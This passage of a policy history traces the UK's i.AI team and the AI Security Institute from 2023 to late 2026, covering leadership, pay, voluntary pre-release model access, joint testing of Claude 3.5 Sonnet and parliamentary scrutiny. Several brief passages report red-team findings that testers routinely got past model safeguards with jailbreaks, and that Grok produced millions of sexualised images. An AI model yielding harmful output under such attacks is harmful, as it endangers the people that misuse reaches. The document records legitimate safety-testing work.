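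Caddy and Medguard are the best evidence for the view that something was lost. Caddy had promising results, and a Microsoft office package is not an obvious replacement for a tool that helps advisers with benefits questions or pharmacists with prescriptions. Murray claimed only that "several" of the pilots were out of date. But i.AI's home page still showed both tools after Starmer had left office in July 2026, so either the closures were partial or nobody had updated the page.

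The staffing evidence doesn't suggest a collapse. i.AI still had about 60 people in the summer of 2026, was recruiting more, and had taken on seven researchers that February under a fellowship for open-source AI. But the headcount would be the same if the founding engineers had left for AI companies and less experienced people had replaced them. Turnover, or the time a new idea takes to reach its first users, would be a better test of whether the merger had slowed the team down.

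On balance, pruning better explains what happened to i.AI, at least up to autumn 2026. The team lost its founding minister and its director, and twice moved further from the centre of power, but it kept building things that ministers liked to announce. The ethics centre, by contrast, had offered ministers advice, some of which they might not have wanted.

i.AI's greater problem may be the one that ended Redbox, since AI companies can turn its next general-purpose idea into a standard product within a year or two. The government was due to publish a strategy in March 2026 on when it should build its own technology and when it should buy. In the same letter that announced the closures, Murray put it on hold.

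## How the AI Security Institute was built, 2023 to 2024

The taskforce that drew staff and attention away from the ethics centre in 2023 began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. On 24 April, Sunak's government promised it £100 million for work on "foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, is mostly about growth and public services rather than safety. The taskforce was to invest in infrastructure and in AI for the public sector, give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and launch its first pilots within six months. Safety was part of the plan largely because people would not adopt a technology they didn't trust.

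By November ministers had given the rest of that programme to other officials and kept the taskforce for safety.

### From taskforce to institute

Sunak's interest seems to have driven the change. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes his meeting at No 10 in May 2023 with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They expected to talk about economic opportunities, but Sunak asked why they had signed a statement comparing the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test their latest models before release, and announced the deal at a technology conference in June.

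That month the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the startup Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. On 7 September ministers renamed his team the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most advanced models. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, they told MPs that the new name reflected the team's role in evaluating risk.

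At the start of November Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of what could go wrong with AI. During the summit the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would keep the research and testing, while the department's policy officials would look for new uses of AI in the public sector and strengthen the country's AI industry. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

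The department called the institute permanent and promised to repeat its 2024-25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. This was a long commitment for such a unit (the Behavioural Insights Team started with two years), but it was not binding. The institute was legally a directorate of DSIT, as the AI Security Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) confirms, so a later minister could close it as easily as any other directorate.

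### Counting years of experience

Hogarth published four progress reports in under nine months, writing them like a founder's updates to investors. Their main measure was the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI.

| Date | Technical staff | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | One researcher | 3 years |
| September 2023 | No figure published | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | Research capacity "tripled" since September | 150 years |
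| Early 2024 | 23 researchers | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 researchers | No figure published |

The one researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD in April 2023 to join a department of about 1,500 civil servants. In its first report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had increased the state's capacity in frontier AI more than tenfold in 11 weeks. This was true by its own measure, the researchers' combined years of experience, but only because the starting point was so low. Years of experience also don't measure what researchers produce, and one senior appointment can add many years to a team's total.

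The quality of the recruits is better evidence. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer in May 2024. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, recalled that a potential recruit had doubted in July 2023 that the taskforce would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined as a research director in February 2024, along with Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford.

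Growth slowed after the summit. The team added only 18 years of combined experience between November and January, and two early appointments ended. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped set up the research programme, returned to university work and campaigning. Rumman Chowdhury, who had come from a non-profit to study AI's effects on society, stepped back about three months after the taskforce announced her appointment. Hogarth said the institute used the time to focus on its core research and engineering. It hoped to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024.

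A team this small could present results at Bletchley after 18 weeks partly because other organisations did some of the work. The taskforce had 11 partners by October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February. ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the risk of cyberattacks. The Vaccine Taskforce had also used outsiders to fill its gaps, but mostly as contractors and secondees.

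### A startup under Treasury rules

The first progress report opened by calling the taskforce "a start-up inside government". In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth wrote of "this vision of a startup inside the government" but did not describe the bureaucracy it had taken to get there. Ilott and Leung used much the same phrase in *Our First Year* that November.

According to a note at the end of its first report, the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, the Treasury controlled its spending in the usual way and DSIT's ministers answered for it in Parliament. The "delegated authority" that ministers had promised in June was therefore not a formal exemption from financial rules. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, the team needed powerful allies to get faster decisions from the normal system.

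Sunak was its most powerful supporter. Hogarth, the chair, reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, so he was tied a little more closely to the host department than Kate Bingham had been. As a technology investor, Hogarth also had conflicts of interest, and he agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

The other half of the leadership came from the civil service. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, had led the prime minister's domestic private office and, earlier, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth credited him with "General Groves" energy, after the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project. Ilott knew whom to call in No 10 when something was stuck, while Hogarth had contacts in AI companies. GDS's founders had spent much of their time fighting officials, whereas the taskforce put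 a well-connected official in charge from its first summer. In November 2023 the department said it would soon look for a chief executive, but a year later Ilott was still running the institute as director.

The taskforce also built links with the intelligence services. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Its offices were in the same Westminster building as the Treasury, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth*. The security links supported the department's main argument for having such a team inside the state, which was that some tests require secret knowledge about weapons. They also gave the institute allies who would keep their jobs after an election.

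Sunak lost office in July 2024, about a year after appointing Hogarth. Labour kept the institute and said it would put it on a statutory footing. Ilott and Leung welcomed this as "a critical step" towards the power and independence it needed. Ministers had promised the ethics centre the same in 2018 but later dropped the plan.

### Pay and hiring

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called recruitment its hardest problem and said, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". According to Perrigo (2024), Jade Leung took a big pay cut to leave OpenAI. The institute still paid very well by civil service standards.

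It did so by splitting each salary into base pay and an allowance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advertised £65,000 to £135,000, depending on level, of which £35,720 to £68,770 was base pay. In the same set of government vacancies, the Department for Work and Pensions offered a lead DevOps engineer up to £89,995, and i.AI offered a lead engineer up to £103,924. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists the 2026 salary bands for technical staff.

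| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150 to £35,150 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645 to £47,645 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380 to £53,380 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395 to £60,395 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

These jobs are outside the pay framework that covers most of the government's digital specialists. The allowance lets the institute nearly double an engineer's salary without raising base pay to match, but the employer's pension contribution, 28.97% in 2026, applies only to the base. The advertised totals for levels 3 to 6 also ran from £65,000 to £135,000 in both years, even though base pay had risen in between, because the increase replaced part of the allowance.

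Hiring relied heavily on temporary contracts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UX Engineer*, another advert from 2024, listed a loan, a secondment or a fixed term of 12 to 24 months. One of the routes was "Temporary (not fair and open)", which refers to the legal exception for some temporary posts.

The selection process looked more like a technology company's. Applicants for the software engineering job could face a coding test, a take-home technical task and up to four interviews. The process was not short, but it tested whether people could program, as McFadden later proposed for the rest of the civil service. The department could not sponsor visas for that job and suggested that foreign applicants might come on secondment from an employer. The AI Security Institute now offers visas for technical roles and accepts almost all nationalities, according to its *Careers*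 page.

The department had turned the taskforce into a long-term body but, judging by the job adverts, had not given most of its new technical recruits long-term jobs. Short contracts suit a taskforce that has to be ready for a summit in November, but they are less suitable for a permanent research institute, where someone who takes six months to learn the work may have only a year left to do it.

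### Computers, a website and Inspect

Researchers who leave an AI company usually lose access to its computers. The second progress report called this the "compute divide" between industry and everyone else. The taskforce at first got its computing power through No 10's data science team. It then helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised AI chips. Isambard-AI was part of a national resource for AI researchers, and the institute was promised priority access to it.

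Large computers let the institute study how models work internally and adapt models of its own. They were less useful for work on the leading commercial models, because the companies kept those on their own machines.

In May 2024 the institute launched its own website and published its fourth progress report there instead of on GOV.UK. This went against GDS's efforts to close separate government websites, but the institute wanted one place for job adverts and research posts aimed at specialists.

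That month the institute also released Inspect, the software it used to run its tests. Anyone can use Inspect for free to give a model a set of tasks and measure how well it does. Sharing the software makes it easier for another government to repeat a test and check the result. By November 2024 some other governments and leading AI companies were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests.

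Hogarth called Inspect one of three "products". Another was the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio led the writing, and the institute provided the secretariat. The third was the institute's first published test results, on models that were already public. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, and safeguards, which are features meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. The researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round safeguards, worked on all the safeguards they described.

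### Research as the main job

The earlier units had used research to inform practical decisions. The Behavioural Insights Team ran trials to find out which letter a department should send, and the Vaccine Taskforce's scientists helped to choose what to buy. The institute needed research to work out how to do its basic task, because there was no agreed way to measure whether an AI model was dangerous. Its founding paper therefore set out a programme of research into safety and methods of testing, including the problem of testers who underestimate what a system can do.

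By the end of 2024 the institute combined several methods of testing AI models. Researchers ran automated tests of hundreds of questions to get a quick idea of a model's abilities. Specialists in a particular threat then questioned the model at length. In "human uplift" studies, people such as novices or computer science students tried to complete potentially harmful tasks with AI, so that researchers could measure how much it helped. Ilott and Leung compared these studies to randomised controlled trials.

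Because the institute did research, it could offer academics the chance to publish and keep their university links. Research also made success harder to show. A department can see that a new website works, but if a test of a model finds nothing alarming, nobody can be sure whether the model is safe or the test was poor. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies.

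### Access by agreement

The companies' promise of "early or priority access" in June 2023 left most of the practical questions open, and TIME's article gives the best account of how they were settled. British officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and examine how it works. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. Officials realised they could do most of the tests they wanted by sending questions to the model, and dropped the request. Some privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

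The next dispute was about whether companies could see the institute's tests. If the institute ran its questions on a company's computers, the company might record them and train a model to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. Irving explained that they could work within this limit by asking about a harmless virus, since a model that gives expert laboratory advice on one virus can probably give it on a dangerous one.

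The taskforce got useful but limited access to the companies' models, on terms the companies could refuse. Its public reports had made the access sound better than it was. In September 2023 it said the companies had committed to "deep model access", so that its researchers would not be constrained.

At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed a plan for testing models before and after release. Hogarth said nine leading companies had signed up, but no law backed the plan. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Donelan told MPs that there would be no AI bill in that session and called the testing agreement a landmark achievement. According to its founding paper, the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

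The largest difference between the institute and its predecessors was that it depended on private companies, most of them American, for the AI systems it studied. It had nothing like GDS's spending controls or the Vaccine Taskforce's large orders to win them over. It could offer some public credibility and expertise, including weapons knowledge that the companies lacked. A company that expected regulation later might also prefer to cooperate early.

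The offer was enough for the institute to begin testing unreleased models by February 2024, and Perrigo reported in September that it had completed two such tests. By November the institute had evaluated 16 models, though it may have tested most of them after release. TIME could identify three that it had tested before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

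### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Before the release, the British institute and its new American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, each tested the model for a limited time and shared their findings with the company. They published a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, on 19 November.

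The two teams ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the previous version of the model and on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. In some tests the model answered questions, and in others it worked as an "agent", meaning it had software tools and could take a series of steps towards a goal.

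| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| UK: cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% |
| US: public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| US: improving an AI model (100% is the best human result) | 57% | 48% |

These results suggest a modest improvement, and some of the differences are too small to mean much. The American cyber test had 40 challenges, so the new model solved 13 and the best of the others solved 14. The British test had 47 challenges at all levels combined, so a gap of seven percentage points is about three challenges at most. But 32 of the 47 were private, so they were unlikely to be in the model's training data. Readers can't assume the same when a company publishes its scores on well-known public tests.

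The tests of safeguards had clearer results. The British team could "routinely" get round the version of the safeguards it tested, and the American team got round them in most cases with jailbreaks that anyone could find. The institutes noted that a company may have other defences against misuse, and that other companies' models had the same weakness.

The public learned least from the biology results. The Americans found that the model did about as well as the other models on multiple-choice questions about research, but mostly much worse than human experts. When given specialised biology software, it sometimes beat the experts. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

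The institutes called their results preliminary. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the joint test took place. The summary doesn't report whether Anthropic changed anything because of it. The public didn't see the results until four weeks after the release. The test was a real technical achievement for a body that had employed one such researcher 17 months earlier, but it is weak evidence that government testing made a product safer.

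### Access and independence under criticism

By spring 2024, MPs were worried about the institute's access to unreleased models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team in a report on 28 May, according to Research Professional News. But it had heard suggestions that some companies were not letting the institute test their models before release. The committee said this, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission", Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release and to name any developer that had refused access.

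The government did not reply until January 2025, after the election, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the law firm Wiggin, the government said it was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after release. At least some of the agreements that ministers had presented as a landmark were therefore unfinished fourteen months after Bletchley. The government also repeated the plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, but said this was meant to strengthen its role in voluntary collaboration.

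Other critics asked how deep the access went. When Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the institute had tested a nearly final model. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) concluded that the institute had probably had "maximally shallow access", because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. He pointed out that Anthropic described its methods for stopping the model from refusing questions as internal. This matters because a tester who gets a refusal can't easily tell whether the model could have given a dangerous answer. His argument rested on what Anthropic had left out, but TIME's later account of the negotiations broadly supports it. He also thought shallow testing was better than none.

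The complaint about independence arose partly because the institute recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then tested those companies' models. A House of Lords committee's report on language models had called for stronger governance and transparency at DSIT and the institute to prevent "regulatory capture", where an industry gains too much influence over the body that oversees it. The UK government reproduced that recommendation in its response. DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy and the usual rules for people leaving government had applied to taskforce appointments, and Hogarth had made his own arrangements. Those measures address personal gain but can do little about a team's reluctance to annoy companies whose cooperation it will need for the next test.

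Irving told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs", and added that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He did not rule out asking for the weights again if the institute built a team that could use them. Leung responded to the broader criticism by arguing that decisions about powerful AI needed a body that represented the public, and that only governments could legitimately provide one. Hogarth stressed that no company or country could manage the risks alone.

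These are good reasons for having the institute, but they don't answer the charge that it was doing free work for rich companies. To answer that, the institute would have to show that its findings had changed what the companies did, and it published little about this. Ilott and Leung said that many results contained sensitive material, which is plausible for biology and cyberattacks. It is less obvious why the institute could not usually say whether a company had fixed a problem, without describing the problem. In December 2025 the institute acknowledged that until then it had mainly shared its results with government and the companies.

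The voluntary system also gave both sides a reason to keep quiet. A company that faced embarrassing publicity after a test might refuse the next one, and the institute would then know less about that company's models. Because the institute had no legal powers, its caution was probably sensible, but it meant that outsiders had to take much of the institute's value on trust. Testing was still voluntary in October 2025, when the minister Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a question about making it compulsory.

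## The AI Security Institute since 2025: new name, new leaders, new department

Labour kept the AI Safety Institute when it took office in July 2024 and left the testing voluntary. On 14 February 2025 the government announced that it would rename the institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, explained the change to MPs in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", meaning risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

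### What the new name added and dropped

Although Kyle stressed continuity, he gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would study crime and security problems jointly with the Home Office. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw more on the National Cyber Security Centre. It would also take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models that anyone can download.

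It is harder to say what the institute lost. Kyle wrote that free speech, bias and discrimination were not at the centre of its work. He said his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere, through a competition to find ways to reduce bias and its work on AI assurance. But three weeks before the renaming, the department had announced it was breaking up the former ethics centre, which had studied bias in algorithms.

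The institute continued to study some of AI's effects on society. In 2025 it published research showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and its website lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its subjects. It also kept the most speculative part of its remit, the possibility that AI models themselves would be a source of danger. Kyle cited Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety and told MPs to consider this possibility as well as the danger from people who misuse the models.

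Supporters accepted the argument for continuity. Brian Sims reported in Security Matters magazine that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had concentrated on security from the start and called the new team and partnerships "the next stage". Dan Raywood, a cybersecurity journalist, thought the change was "more than a new name" because it gave departments a chance to reach a shared understanding of the problem.

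Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, a research institute that often criticises the AI industry, was more suspicious. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, she took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. She welcomed the prospect of the AI Security Institute examining the risks of those uses, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would lead to systems being approved too early. She also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

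Khlaaf's second point was stronger, because Kyle's own statement described the institute's work as rooted in its partnerships with AI companies. As for superficial scrutiny, by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. But those were commercial models, and Khlaaf was mainly worried about AI in defence, where the public is less likely to see the results.

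### Staff, money and models tested

In May 2026 the New York Times put the institute's staff at roughly 100, in an article reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is probably too low, because a description on the institute's website, written before the director changed in August 2026, lists over 100 technical staff as well as separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. By the institute's own count, its technical team had roughly tripled since May 2024.

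The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year. The New York Times reported government backing of £360 million, which is probably a total for several years, since it equals about five and a half years of funding at that rate. The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual budget.

In his autumn Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. If the existing £66 million a year continues, the new money would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or by just over a third if spread over five.

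No 10 later spoke of another £500 million in the Budget for AI testing and security, but that sum also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Treasury's package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The institute already works on biology and cyberattacks, so other well-funded bodies will soon be working in the same areas. The ethics centre lost staff time and ministers' attention in similar circumstances in 2023. However, the new bodies will mainly detect threats rather than test models, and they may use the institute's research.

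The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models from leading companies. It had evaluated 16 by November 2024, so it has since tested about one a month. Outsiders can't break the figure down. When an MP or peer asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had each provided their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing.

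Narayan also said that the institute's findings led to "tangible changes" in models before companies released them. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, made a similar claim to the New York Times. His team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and he said that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Their statements partly answer the old complaint that nobody could tell whether the tests changed anything, but both men work for the government and neither described a specific fix.

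Accounts differ on how much the testers see. The institute says it has privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", but The Star's article says the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be partly true if the companies discuss their general methods but withhold the details.

### The founders step back

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, the taskforce's first researcher, left the civil service in August 2024. The three people who had run the institute day to day stayed longer, but all of them left or announced that they would leave their full-time jobs there between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026.

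Ollie Ilott, the founding director, was the first leader to leave, when DSIT promoted him to interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director but returned to GCHQ within a year. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the institute confirmed Beaumont's appointment only when the publication asked, the month after he started. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to become "a lasting authority on AI security".

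Geoffrey Irving, who had been research director and then chief scientist, announced in a May 2026 blog post, *Reflections on AISI*, that he was leaving. He was moving back to California for family reasons and would set up a non-profit to research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He would continue to advise the institute, and he invited experienced researchers to apply for his job.

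In August 2025, Keir Starmer made Jade Leung his adviser on AI, and she stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer. She gave up both roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Andy Burnham's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

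| Person | Early role | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Still chair in May 2026 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | First researcher | Left in August 2024 |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Promoted within DSIT in autumn 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Announced his exit in May 2026 and stays as an adviser |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair from autumn 2026 |
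| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser who helped set up the institute | Director from August 2026 |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the 2023 taskforce | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 |

As the last two rows show, the institute replaced some of its founders with other people from its founding period. This is the main reason not to treat these departures as a repeat of 2015, when GDS lost its minister, director and deputy director in one year. Neither de Zoete nor Burnikell was new to the institute, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that they would "join" it. De Zoete had played a key part in setting it up, and had also founded a startup that helped people with their household bills. Burnikell had been there since it was the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, and had most recently led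 its research and evaluation teams as a deputy director.

The people who left also gave reasons that had little to do with the institute. This is not strong evidence, since people who leave a job often cite their families, whatever the real cause. But Irving also said that friction with the rest of government had "in many ways reduced over time", and that in his experience a team that got results from its freedom tended to get more of it. He had reason to be polite because he was still going to advise the institute, but he could have left the subject out.

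The institute had always expected some turnover. Several staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay to work there, and some described the job to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", implying that it was temporary. The institute's weakness is scientific leadership. Irving and Leung came from AI companies, and their reputations probably helped to attract other researchers. De Zoete and Burnikell know government well, but they don't have the same appeal to researchers. Chris Summerfield, who was still listed as research director before the summer, is one of the few early scientific leaders left.

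### From a dissolved department to the Cabinet Office

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the institute's host department on 22 July. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains where the department's parts went.

| Part of DSIT | New home |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service, including i.AI | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
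| Science and innovation | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which brings together No 10 and the Cabinet Office teams that serve him directly. It includes the AI Taskforce, which runs the government's overall AI strategy and is unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.

The government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged in the departments where they could do most good. This is a reasonable case for spreading DSIT's work across departments, but not for moving AI to the centre. The government justified that move by the urgency of getting the civil service to use AI. It moved the institute "to deliver this step change", as if the institute's job were to help officials adopt AI. It did not explain in the announcement why the institute would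 be better at testing dangerous capabilities from the Cabinet Office.

The Institute for Government called the whole change "a mistake". In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop conceded that DSIT had struggled to influence other departments at first, but argued that it had brought related subjects together and was beginning to work well after just over three years. She thought Burnham could have given it stronger backing. Reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay alignment and lost productivity. Businesses and research bodies also have to work out whom to deal with.

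Dunlop's best example was AI, whose minister now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contained GDS or i.AI. Dunlop doubted that the centre would do better at getting departments to adopt AI, because GDS had struggled to change them from the Cabinet Office. MPs had reported in June that GDS was still suffering from its previous move, which supports her point about disruption.

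However, GDS did best in the Cabinet Office while Francis Maude was there and struggled after he left, so its sponsor mattered more than its location. Dunlop's criticism also applies less directly to the AI Security Institute, which she did not discuss. The institute doesn't need other departments to adopt anything, and its partners in the security services already work closely with the centre of government. It moved nearer to the prime minister just as i.AI moved for the third time in two years, to a department that is also responsible for sport.

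The institute still had some of the problems she described. Within about ten weeks of the announcement, it had a new department, a new accounting officer, a new director and a new chief strategy officer, and its chief technology officer had given up her post. The government did not explain how it would divide work between the institute and the AI Taskforce, though Leung's new roles give her a place in both. At the end of November, four months after Burnham dissolved DSIT, the institute's website still described it as part of that department.

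### A month without Anthropic's newest model

The institute's dependence on American companies became a political problem in September. In April it had been the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. But when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it did not give the institute access. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

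The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help reduce them. He pointed out that he had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

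Anthropic had not made the decision alone. The White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had examined them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published on 25 September and drawing on a Politico report. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a reason "because they're American companies".

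The British government announced on 12 October that it had kept its early access after all. Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for this, credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. However, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about how permanent any such outcome was.

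In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) had called the loss of access "a humbling moment" for a body that calls itself a startup in government. She described the earlier arrangement as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. The October agreement restored access but did not change that arrangement. Still, the institute recovered in about a month, and probably would not have done so without a minister willing to spend time on it.

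### Questions from Parliament

MPs also had difficulty getting access to the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter to de Zoete. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. According to Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee got no confirmation for almost two months and was then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", he wrote, and he asked for an answer by 15 September.

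The institute changed both its department and its director between the committee's request and Byrne's letter, so it may simply have lost track of the meeting. But no law requires it to report to Parliament, as one could if it were a statutory body, so MPs depend on ministers' answers and on meetings like this one. Such meetings are a weak check if a committee has to send a formal complaint to get a date.

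In May Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that the institute's tests had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that many of those cases were already illegal and that the government was discussing further policy. In January he had refused to say whether xAI gave the institute early access. MPs therefore could not tell from his answers whether the institute's science had failed to catch the problem or the voluntary system had failed to give it access to the model.

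Dodds was arguably asking too much of the institute, which has no power to stop a release and spends most of its effort on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But ministers had prompted the question by giving the institute a team on criminal misuse and naming sexual abuse among its concerns.

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in October in The House, a magazine about Parliament, Ros Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but saw it as "treading a delicate path". The institute has earned AI companies' cooperation partly by not being a regulator, but the more politicians want someone to control those companies, the less satisfied they will be with a body that can only test and advise. The Treasury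 announced the extra £120 million the morning after the article appeared, so ministers at least thought the institute was worth expanding.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest sign of the institute's standing came at the end of November, when de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the pace of AI development. He asked them to publish it, and on 30 November it appeared on the institute's website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) and on GOV.UK (AI Security Institute, 2026).

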